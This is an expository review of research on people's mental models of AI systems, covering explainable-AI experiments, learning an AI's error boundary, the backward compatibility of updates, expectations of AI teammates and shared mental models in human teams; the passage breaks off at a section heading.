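At the workshop, participants will work in pairs, and one partner will elicit the other's mental model of a coding agent or an image generator, using a method of their choice. If two pairs produce different models of the same coding agent, the difference could come from the method or the person. To tell which, researchers would need to use several methods on the same people and vary the order, because the first method might influence the answers to the next.

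## Explaining an AI system in order to correct the user's model

One sentence can correct a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. Most mistaken beliefs about AI systems are harder to correct, because even the developers often cannot briefly explain why a system produced a particular output. Much research on explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make such systems understandable, assumes that explanations improve users' mental models and that better mental models lead to better decisions. Experiments support the first assumption more than the second.

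### Rule lists and heat maps

The first AI systems with explanation facilities were expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) traces this work to the 1970s and notes that the early explanations tended to be logical rationales. These were fairly easy to produce, because the program could list the rules it had just applied. If a medical program recommended a drug because of a fever and a blood test, a doctor could read both reasons and dispute either. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) describes a study by Suermondt and Cooper in which doctors who consulted a program of this kind made fewer errors if it also explained its diagnoses.

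A neural network computes its output from a large number of learned numerical weights rather than a list of rules, so researchers have to work out afterwards what influenced the output. One way is to cover part of a photograph and see whether the network's answer changes. If hiding a dog's head changes the answer from "dog" to "cushion", the head was probably important. A heat map called a saliency map shows that region in a bright colour, so the user learns which part of the picture mattered but not why.

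*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and Peters, 2026) reviewed 107 experimental studies of how people respond to explanations. The earliest, by Mao and Benbasat, dates from 2001. Only a few more appeared before 2018, when the number began to rise sharply.

### Why an explanation should help

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out the reasoning behind much of this work as a chain of hypotheses: good and satisfying explanations enable users to develop a good mental model of the AI system, which in turn enables them to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. Users need the model because an explanation usually concerns something the system has already done, whereas they have to decide what to do next time. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* points out that the model also affects which further explanations they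 will need.

An explanation succeeds if it makes the user's trust more appropriate, even when that means less trust. For example, a driver who learns that adaptive cruise control doesn't react to traffic cones should trust it less near roadworks.

Hoffman and colleagues proposed separate measures for the different stages. Independent researchers judge the explanation against a checklist, without involving users. Users then rate how satisfying they found it. To assess the mental model, a researcher can compare a user's account of the system with an expert's. In their cruise control example, the expert account contains ten concepts, such as the car's speed and the rotation of the drive shaft, seven relations and six complete propositions. A user who mentions only those two concepts has covered 20% of the concepts. Trust and performance need separate measures.

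Each stage needs its own measure because success at one may not lead to success at the next. Hoffman and colleagues warn that the link between a good model and good performance is "not to be taken for granted", and cite two studies. St-Cyr and Burns found that people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. Berry and Broadbent found that people could control a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly.

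Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers could elicit mental models from only 10 to 12 participants and, if good models went with good performance, use performance as a proxy for the model in later studies. That sample is too small to establish how closely the two are related. If they correlated at 0.6 among twelve people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.9.

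### The office door and the radio station

Tullio and colleagues tested whether people come to understand an AI system by using it at work. They put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen showed an estimate, on a scale from red to green, of how interruptible the manager was at that moment. A statistical model made this estimate from sound, keyboard and mouse activity, the windows open on the manager's computer and nearby wireless networks. It had learned from three months of the managers' own reports of their interruptibility, which they gave when prompted once an hour.

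For six weeks, the researchers followed eight people who worked for these managers and had no programming knowledge, and interviewed each of them five times. One of the two groups also saw up to three of the signals that contributed most to the current estimate, such as "talking detected".

The participants' beliefs about what the system sensed became more accurate, but only because they dropped wrong guesses. They named 2.1 correct sensors on average in the first week and 2.0 in the last. Their reasons for dropping a guess were not always good. One participant correctly ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother". Another incorrectly ruled out sound because the display had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office.

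Beliefs about how the system turned these signals into a colour hardly changed. One participant thought throughout that the manager set the display by hand. When the screen was red although the manager was free, the participant supposed that the manager had finished what she was doing and not yet changed the setting. The participant could see the contributing signals but took them to be the manager's justification for the colour. This reasoning looks like one of the "knowledge shields" that Hoffman and colleagues discuss, which are arguments people use to preserve an oversimplified understanding.

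Showing people the signals did not significantly change how many sensors they identified correctly. When they learned of a new sensor from the screen, they had usually forgotten it by the next week, except for sound. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) cites the study as showing that explanation helped people discard misconceptions, but people who saw no explanation discarded them too. However, the study had only eight participants, and the two versions of the screen were in different buildings, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

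Teaching people beforehand worked better. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio service that they could adjust by rating songs or telling it to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson in how to use it. About half, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how it worked. The program treated artists as similar if people described them in similar words, and it gave distinctive words more weight than common ones. Someone who knew this could infer that "Merseybeat" would steer the station more effectively than "oldies".

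Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would achieve a given result. Each right answer counted as +1 and each wrong answer as −1, multiplied by the participant's confidence on a scale from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 to +24. The group with the extra 15-minute lesson scored significantly higher, both straight after the lesson and five days later. Neither group's average changed significantly over those five days, although the researchers had asked everyone to use the radio for at least two hours.

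### Explaining the moves of a tank

Anderson and colleagues explained an AI's decisions one at a time. They built a simple game in which an AI agent controls a tank and repeatedly chooses an object to attack. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its friends do. The agent was trained through reinforcement learning, playing thousands of games and gradually adjusting its estimates of how many points each action would eventually bring.

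The researchers showed 14 of the agent's decisions to 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Before each decision, participants predicted what the tank would attack, and then they saw what it did. They were also shown a saliency map, a set of reward bars, both or neither. To make the saliency maps, the researchers altered one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and recorded how much the agent's estimate changed.

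Reward bars split the estimate into parts. For an action a in situation s, the agent's total estimate Q is the sum of its estimates for six types of reward and penalty:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. In this invented example, with the six types reduced to two, it attacks the small fort:

| Points the agent expects | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
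|---|---|---|
| From damage to enemies | +150 | +110 |
| From damage to friends | −80 | −30 |
| Total | +70 | +80 |

The totals show which fort the agent prefers, but users need the parts to see that it expects to both gain more and lose more by attacking the large fort.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither, but people who had seen only one did not. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and found a significant difference. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

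Some of this improvement may come from vocabulary. A quarter of the basic marks were for recognising that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the researchers had introduced the reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score, 36 had seen the bars. Vocabulary is less likely to explain another result. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even though it seemed never to attack a friend when it had another option. This prediction was left over from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked at random. Only eight people noticed this oddity, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

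The results for prediction were less encouraging. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. At one of these, a participant with both explanations tried to consider the health of the agent's tank, which objects were enemies and how healthy those enemies were, and predicted the wrong target. A participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the tank would attack the weakest enemy. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Reward bars did seem to help people with one peculiarity of the agent, which ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. But no group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions.

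Whether the explanations improved people's mental models therefore depends on the measure. Rouse and Morris's definition includes both explaining a system and predicting it. Here, people given both explanations were better at explaining the agent but not reliably better at predicting it.

An explanation can also fail because people don't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a project that set out to test how the design of explanations affects trust. The researchers had assumed that participants would read all the explanations in detail, but their data showed otherwise. They also came to doubt that people needed to read an explanation in detail to get something useful from it. Studies of explanations may therefore be measuring the effect of a brief look rather than a careful reading.

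### Better models without better decisions

Kulesza and colleagues examined whether a better mental model of the radio led to better stations. Nobody can measure objectively whether a playlist suits someone's taste, so they asked participants how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. The extra lesson on how the radio worked made no significant difference to satisfaction. Participants' final understanding did not predict satisfaction either, accounting for only about 2% of the variation.

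Improvement over the five days had a slightly stronger relationship with the results. People whose scores rose most were more likely to say that their effort had been worthwhile, but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. It explained 6% of the variation in satisfaction, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that changes in people's models predicted their satisfaction, which is a generous reading of these figures. Some of the improvement was probably chance, since people who guess badly on a first test tend to do better on the next. The music library also lacked songs that some participants wanted, a problem that understanding the system better could not have fixed.

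Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, report a sharper conflict between understanding and performance. Anchoring bias is the tendency to give too much weight to early information. People who first saw an AI system's strengths formed a more accurate picture of its abilities but relied on it too much. Those who first saw its weaknesses underestimated it, but made significantly fewer errors because they relied more on themselves.

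Someone who underrates a system has a reason to check its answers, while someone who knows roughly how good it is can still accept a wrong one. Underrating the system helped in this task because people could do well on their own. With a system much better than its users, the same first impression might have led to more errors.

Reinhard and colleagues found similar gaps across the literature. Studies generally reported that explanations made AI systems more understandable, but greater understanding did not always bring greater trust. Explanations improved people's performance in some studies but made no difference or worsened it in others. Researchers variously attributed the poorer results to information overload, priming and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In one study in the review, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who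 could predict what a system would do still had trouble spotting its errors when they had too much information about it.

The findings on trust are hard to interpret because a good explanation should lower trust in a bad system. Measuring trust alone therefore cannot show whether an explanation worked. Researchers also have to record whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Many of the studies in the review used mock-ups, which let researchers control how often the "AI" is wrong. But participants then have no real system to learn about, and the mock-up's errors may lack the patterns that a good mental model would capture.

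Some explanations harm the user's understanding of the task itself. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied incorrect explanations that accompanied correct advice. The 160 participants picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations, and they still understood how to do the task less well after the AI's help had ended. The explanations also reduced the joint performance of person and AI.

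An accurate explanation of an AI system's output can improve the user's model of the system while making their model of the subject worse. Suppose a birdwatching app correctly identifies a hawk but highlights the tail when the distinguishing mark is on the wing. The user may then misidentify the next hawk they see without the app, even if the highlight accurately shows what the app relied on.

### The feeling of understanding

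Many studies simply ask people whether an explanation was satisfying. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system, and their scale includes statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying." To check the scale, they had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that just missed statistical significance with so few people. But the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The volunteers may have disliked the gaps without noticing the errors, so the test doesn't show whether people would rate a detailed, fluent but false explanation poorly.

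Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 work on the illusion of explanatory depth showed that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. A driver may feel sure of how cruise control works until someone asks how it measures the car's speed. Having to explain the mechanism can correct the illusion, according to research that Hoffman and colleagues cite, but reading someone else's explanation may strengthen it. Mueller and colleagues warn that more explanatory material can make a system seem more trustworthy without increasing understanding.

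Similarly, experience with the radio made people who hadn't had the extra lesson more confident in their account of the program, but didn't significantly improve their understanding of it. On the first day, they rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who'd had the lesson. After five days, their confidence had risen to 5.25, close to the other group's 5.3, though their understanding was still worse.

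It also matters when researchers ask people about an explanation. Mueller and colleagues describe Alam's work on a simulated medical diagnosis system. Giving reasons for particular decisions raised people's immediate satisfaction, while explaining how the system worked in general affected their final judgements of how well they understood it. A researcher who asked about satisfaction after each diagnosis might therefore favour a different kind of explanation from one who asked about understanding at the end.

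Tests are not automatically better than ratings, and *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) criticises both. A proxy task is an artificial exercise that stands in for the real one, such as predicting what an AI will diagnose when the real job is to diagnose the patient. People doing the proxy task have to study the explanation because the answer depends on it, but a doctor treating a patient can accept or reject the AI's advice without reading the explanation. An explanation could therefore help people with the proxy task and make no difference to the real one, especially if people read as little as the 2025 study found. Predicting the tank's next move was a proxy task, since nobody had to make a decision with the agent's help. The tank experiment therefore provides evidence about mental models but little evidence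 about performance.

### Explanations built for developers

Defenders of explainable AI can reply that these experiments show the weakness of particular explanations, many of which were never designed for ordinary users. Their best support comes from Mueller and colleagues, who complain that developers of new systems often start with an untested idea of what makes a good explanation and then build an algorithm to implement it. A picture of a network's inner layers may help an engineer find a fault but be useless to a loan officer. Mueller and colleagues also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that people typically did not use interpretability tools as their designers intended.

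The office study fits this reply fairly well. "Talking detected" is plain English, but the screen didn't show how the system combined its signals or what it had learned from the managers' reports. Tullio and colleagues suspected that the feedback was too detailed and low-level to change how people thought the system worked. Presentation also seems to matter. Reinhard and colleagues cite a study by Chien and colleagues in which summaries in ordinary language worked better than graphs.

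The reply is less convincing as a defence of the link between understanding and performance. Kulesza and colleagues' lesson was very accessible, with a human teacher, a slideshow and illustrated examples. It improved people's mental models, but they did not report better stations. The longer video about the writing assistant also improved understanding without reducing the errors in people's letters. Neither result can be blamed on an explanation that only a developer could follow.

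It can be difficult to give laypeople a complete explanation without overwhelming them. Kulesza and colleagues included both aims in their principles for explaining AI to non-experts. Anderson and colleagues followed these principles, and described saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". People who received both saliency maps and reward bars had up to four rows of maps to consider as well as the bars, and some complained that it was confusing.

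More recent work has tried explanations organised around users' questions. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2026) tested some with AI novices in eight focus groups and twelve individual interviews. The groups could pool their knowledge to make sense of the explanations but relied heavily on social dynamics. Individuals concentrated better but had nobody to discuss the explanations with. The study is useful for designing explanations, but it compared groups with individuals, so it cannot show whether explanations designed for novices lead to better decisions than those designed for developers.

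Conversational AI might address some of the defenders' complaints, since a user can ask a chatbot to rephrase an explanation or go into more detail. But the answers may still be inaccurate, and a fluent one could easily strengthen the illusion of understanding. Reinhard and colleagues found that experiments had mostly concerned recommender and decision-support systems, and called for more work on generative AI and agents.

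Another proposal is to explain only when the user asks. At four of the tank's 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. Alam found that explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, such as when the system made an error or changed its diagnosis. An experiment that explains every decision could therefore fail to detect a real benefit because many of the explanations are useless.

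But users have to know when to ask. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge. The radio listeners who had grown confident in a poor model had little reason to look for a gap, and neither did the office worker who thought the manager was setting the display by hand.

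## Knowing when an AI system will be wrong

Users who could tell which of an AI system's answers were likely to be wrong would know when to ask for an explanation, and could often do without one. To do this, they need a model of the system's error boundary, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define in *Beyond Accuracy* as a function that labels each input true if the system's output for it is correct and false if it isn't. The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates the system's possible outputs. A spam filter's decision boundary separates the messages it marks as spam from those it delivers, while its error boundary separates the messages it classifies correctly from those it doesn't.

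People can learn an error boundary without knowing how the system works. Someone who has noticed that the filter often junks airline tickets can look for those in the junk folder and ignore the rest. Kandul (2023) likewise points out that people may be able to predict an AI's performance from its past accuracy, without an explanation of how it works. The longer video that Rismani and colleagues showed their participants explained how the writing assistant worked but not which suggestions would contain errors. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that, in the word-guessing game Gero and colleagues studied, players who won more often had better estimates of the AI's abilities. Good estimates may have helped them win, or playing well may have shown them more of what the AI could do.

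### What a 90% accurate adviser is worth

Suppose an AI adviser judges 100 objects and is right about 90 of them. For each object, a person can accept the advice or override it and compute the answer. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, and overriding earns nothing. Bansal and colleagues used these payoffs to imitate high-stakes decisions. The adviser's ten errors are all on small circles, five red and five blue. The objects also include ten small squares.

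| What the person overrides | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Earnings in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 90 | 10 | 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 |
| Small red circles | 90 | 5 | 90 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 280 |
| Everything small | 80 | 0 | 80 × 4 = 320 |
| Small circles | 90 | 0 | 90 × 4 = 360 |

The adviser is equally accurate in every row, but earnings depend on what the person knows about its errors. Someone who knows only that it is 90% accurate should accept everything and earn 200 cents, because accepting is worthwhile at these payoffs whenever the advice is more than 80% likely to be right. Someone who overrides only small red circles has an over-fitted model, which misses some of the errors, while someone who overrides everything small has an over-generalised one.

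A more accurate adviser can also earn a person less money. If an adviser is right 95% of the time but its errors follow no pattern, the person does best by accepting all its advice, which earns 95 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 300 cents. Someone who knows about the small circles earns 60 cents more with the 90% accurate adviser.

### Learning Marvin's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues had people play this game with an adviser called Marvin. Players decided whether each object on an imaginary assembly line was defective. The researchers generated the right answers by a random rule, and players were not supposed to learn how to judge the objects themselves. To score well, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong. The researchers recruited 25 players online for each version of the game.

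On average, players got closer to the best possible score as the game went on. One player, whose Marvin was always wrong about small circles, lost money on a small red one and began to override its advice about those, but kept accepting its advice about small blue ones. Later the player learned to override the advice about blue ones too, then made a mistake on another red one. The player took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant, and made no more mistakes after that.

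The researchers varied how simple the error boundary was. Players scored higher when Marvin was wrong only about red squares, for example, than when it was wrong about both red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible patterns to consider. But scores rose when a single rule had an added condition, such as when Marvin failed only on small red circles. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

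The researchers also varied how random the errors were. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong about the others. Players found these versions harder than the one without randomness, but still improved. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. Only about half of the players made the best choice in that version, and this hardly changed with practice. Nobody could have predicted all of those errors. Players also had less to gain from learning the rule, because accepting advice about an object that didn't fit it earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4.

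The experiment probably makes error boundaries look easier to learn than they are. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, but some of those excluded may have been trying hard and failing. Players also found out after every decision whether it had been right, which a doctor may not learn for months. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

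### Updates that break a good model

Suppose the developers replace the 90% accurate adviser with one that is 95% accurate. The new version gets every small circle right but is wrong about five large red squares. A person who has learned the old error boundary will keep overriding the ten small circles and accepting the other 90 recommendations, five of which are now wrong. They earn 85 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 260 cents, which is 100 cents less than before the update.

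If the five remaining errors had been on small circles, the person would still have earned 360 cents, and could have earned more after noticing which small circles were now safe. Bansal and colleagues call an update backward compatible if it still gets right what the old version got right. By their measure, the first update is 94% compatible (85 of 90) and the second 100%. In a companion study, they found that a more accurate but incompatible update can reduce a team's performance. They recommend that developers penalise new errors during training if the errors are in cases where users have learned to trust the system.

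Keeping an updated AI system compatible with what users have learned about its errors may mean giving up some accuracy, and users of an incompatible system can eventually learn when the new version is wrong. Compatibility is therefore most valuable when errors have serious consequences and are so rare that relearning takes a long time.

### What people expect of an AI teammate

Marvin's players had no reason to expect mistakes about one shape more than another, but people who use a familiar kind of system usually have expectations about it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues measured these expectations with trivia questions. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an AI. The researchers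 had chosen human and AI teammates that were about equally accurate on each topic.

A third of the participants never saw the actual scores. On average, they rated an AI teammate 3 points above themselves and a human teammate 0.8 points above. The others saw the scores after each set and made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets. Even after all 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI teammates about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate human teammates.

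To infer the beliefs behind these estimates, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam score depends on both the student's ability and the exam's difficulty, so 8 out of 12 could be a good result on a hard exam or a poor one on an easy exam. If many students take several exams, a computer can separate ability from difficulty by finding the values of each that best reproduce all the scores. In the simplest version, a student's expected score depends on a − d, where a is the student's ability and d is the exam's difficulty.

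Kelly and colleagues applied this to the scores that participants *thought* their teammates had achieved. Here, a is the ability the participant believes the teammate has, and d is how hard the participant believes the questions are for that teammate. On questions about cities, for example, participants thought an accurate human teammate was 16 percentage points more likely than they were to answer correctly, and an equally accurate AI was 27 points more likely.

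The researchers then tested different accounts of participants' mental models by comparing how well versions of the formula predicted later estimates. A version with a separate ability for each topic did better than one with a single overall ability, so participants recognised that their teammates had strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person. In fact, the human and AI teammates were about equally uneven across topics. Kelly and colleagues call this expectation a "general intelligence" bias. It could lead people to rely on an AI too much in its weakest topic and too little in its strongest.

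The participants were online workers answering trivia questions, and their AI teammates were language models available in January 2023. Current models would probably meet the participants' high expectations about trivia. People can still make the separate mistake of expecting the same standard in every subject, even with a much better model.

### Generalising from one answer

Researchers say language models have a "jagged frontier" of abilities because they can fail at tasks that look easier than, or similar to, those they do well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability is uneven and users cannot infer where it is weak. An autopilot's surprising behavior follows from rules that an analyst can search, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for a language model. Users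 have to guess how reliable it will be on other questions from the few answers they have seen.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for this guessing. In their example of how it can go wrong, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits uses it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics uses it for all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided, a third of the answers are wrong, even though the second model can do everything the first can and more.

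To study how people generalise, the researchers asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed people the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. A program trained on the judgements predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

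Vafa and colleagues then used this program in place of real people to assess eight language models. GPT-4 did best when the simulated users relied on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but worst when they required 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the evidence for the reversal is weak, because at the 99% threshold all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are also old now. The calculus example is a better reason for concern, since it applies to any model with gaps where users don't expect them.

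People may generalise badly because they assume that what is hard for them is also hard for AI systems. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* notes that a person who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and will often admit to not knowing the subject, whereas language models' mistakes are less clustered. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the assumption with school mathematics problems in *Human Learning about AI*. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

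In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a generally accurate parenting chatbot. If someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw less understandable ones.

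A later experiment did not find the same effect on people's choices. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen it fail at simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen it fail at complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

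Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions depend on whether the errors match their expectations and on how clearly they can see the pattern. Failing at simple diagrams is unexpected, but it is as easy to notice as failing at complex ones. This would fit the experiment with Marvin, whose players learned an arbitrary rule about shapes and colours. The participants bid cautiously in any case. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, bids matching their expected winnings would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may explain some of the difference.

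### Knowing what you are better at

Marvin's players got the right answer whenever they overrode it. Real users can be wrong too, so they need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's error boundary. Suppose an AI reads 95% of adults' X-rays correctly but only 60% of children's. A doctor who knows this might override it on children's X-rays. If the doctor reads only 50% of those correctly, more children will get the wrong diagnosis than if the doctor had relied on the AI.

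Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that people who make decisions with an AI need three mental models:

- A domain model covers the subject itself, including what the data represent and what causes what.
- An information processing model covers how the AI turns inputs into recommendations and when these are reliable.
- A complementarity awareness model covers when the person is better than the AI and when the AI is better.

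In their example, an AI monitoring a factory reports an anomaly because the temperature has dropped suddenly and then risen gradually. The engineer understands that the AI is reacting to this pattern, but she also knows that the pattern probably means someone opened a window in winter, which doesn't affect the product. She is confident enough in her own judgement to dismiss the alert. Her decision depends mostly on her knowledge of the factory. She might well have dismissed the alert without knowing anything about how the AI detects anomalies, as long as she could see the temperatures.

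Holstein and Satzger propose improving the first model with context about the data, the second with transparency about the AI's reasoning, and the third with feedback on the performance of both the person and the AI. They predict that each of these measures will improve the team's decisions, but they have not tested this. Their second model combines knowledge of how an AI works with knowledge of when it is reliable, but a person can have the former without the latter.

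A person can also misjudge what the AI adds. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes an MIT study that found even a very capable assistant can reduce a team's accuracy if the person doesn't realise that its advice repeats what they already know. An estate agent who values a house mainly by its size might become more confident when an AI gives a similar valuation, even though the AI also relied mainly on size.

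### Matching trust to reliability

Holstein and Satzger describe appropriate reliance as following an AI's advice when it is correct and trusting one's own expertise when the advice is flawed. A team's overall accuracy can hide inappropriate reliance. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports a study by researchers at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers. They judged 62.5% correctly on their own, 61.7% with help from one AI assistant and 64.5% with help from another. Help improved their judgements when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, help reduced the share of errors they caught from 36.7% to 20.6%.

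AI advice can also make people forget how little they know. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which advice lowered accuracy from 27% to 9% and the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. According to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI was regularly wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show what ordinary advice would do. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because participants who couldn't check the advice could still have said they were unsure.

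Explanations of individual answers have had mixed results, but developers could describe the error boundary directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases, which developers can measure by testing. A hospital might tell its doctors that an AI is less reliable on children's X-rays. This is harder for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list in advance every kind of question people will ask.

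Users could instead ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that most of the language models it tested could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. But all the models tested were overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. A user might therefore learn more by asking a model which of two tasks it is more likely to get wrong than by asking for its chance of success at either.

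## Shared models, and the machine's model of its user

Players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned to predict when Marvin, the AI adviser, would be wrong, but Marvin had no model of the players. In human teams, members predict each other's actions. A nurse in an operating theatre can hold out the next instrument before the surgeon asks for it, because both know the operation and the nurse knows how this surgeon works. Researchers use the term "shared mental model" for the overlap or agreement between team members' models of the task and of each other.

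Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed the idea in 1993 as a way to study team training. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, review the research that followed. In the original proposal, each team member has as many as four models:

- The task model covers what the team has to do, such as the steps of the operation and what to do if the patient bleeds.
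- The equipment model covers the instruments and monitors and how they work.
- The team model covers what the other members are like, for example that this surgeon hates interruptions.
- The team interaction model covers roles and communication, such as who speaks to the anaesthetist and when.

Later researchers often reduce these to two, a task model and a team model.

### How much a team needs to share

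In theory, people with similar models expect the same things, so they can anticipate each other's needs. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, Lim and Klein found that teams performed better when their members had similar models of the task and of teamwork. Other researchers found a similar relationship in simulated air combat and in business simulations.

Andrews and colleagues conclude that similarity alone improves performance, but correlations can't establish this. They also report that communication and shared models reinforce each other, so a team that talks a lot may do well because of the talking and come to share models as a by-product. They don't say how strong the relationships were, and they criticise many experiments for never measuring the models. In one study, the researchers assumed that teammates with the same displays had the same task model.

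Sharing a model is enough when any convention will do, such as passing on the right in a corridor, but when there is a correct answer, the model must also be accurate. As Cooke and colleagues put it, "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". Several studies have found that teams with more accurate task models do better, though the effect was only marginally significant in some.

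Full overlap can also waste a team's capacity to know different things. Suppose that two rescue teams, each with a searcher and a medic, answer five questions about searching and five about first aid:

| | Team of specialists | Like-minded team |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher gets right | All 5 on searching, none on first aid | All 5 on searching, none on first aid |
| Medic gets right | None on searching, all 5 on first aid | All 5 on searching, none on first aid |
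| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Questions both members answer alike | 0% | 100% |
| Questions at least one member gets right | 100% | 50% |

Two searchers with the same knowledge give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, and neither can treat a casualty. A searcher and a medic can do both jobs, provided the searcher knows to ask the medic about first aid. Psychologists call this arrangement transactive memory, in which people use each other as memory aids, so only one of them needs to remember each fact. They still need a shared model of who knows what.

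Knowing something about a teammate's job also seems to help. Cooke and colleagues found that teams often became less specialised over time, and that members' growing knowledge of each other's roles was associated with better performance. The best amount of overlap in knowledge probably depends on how easily teammates can ask each other for what they don't know.

### Adding an AI system to the team

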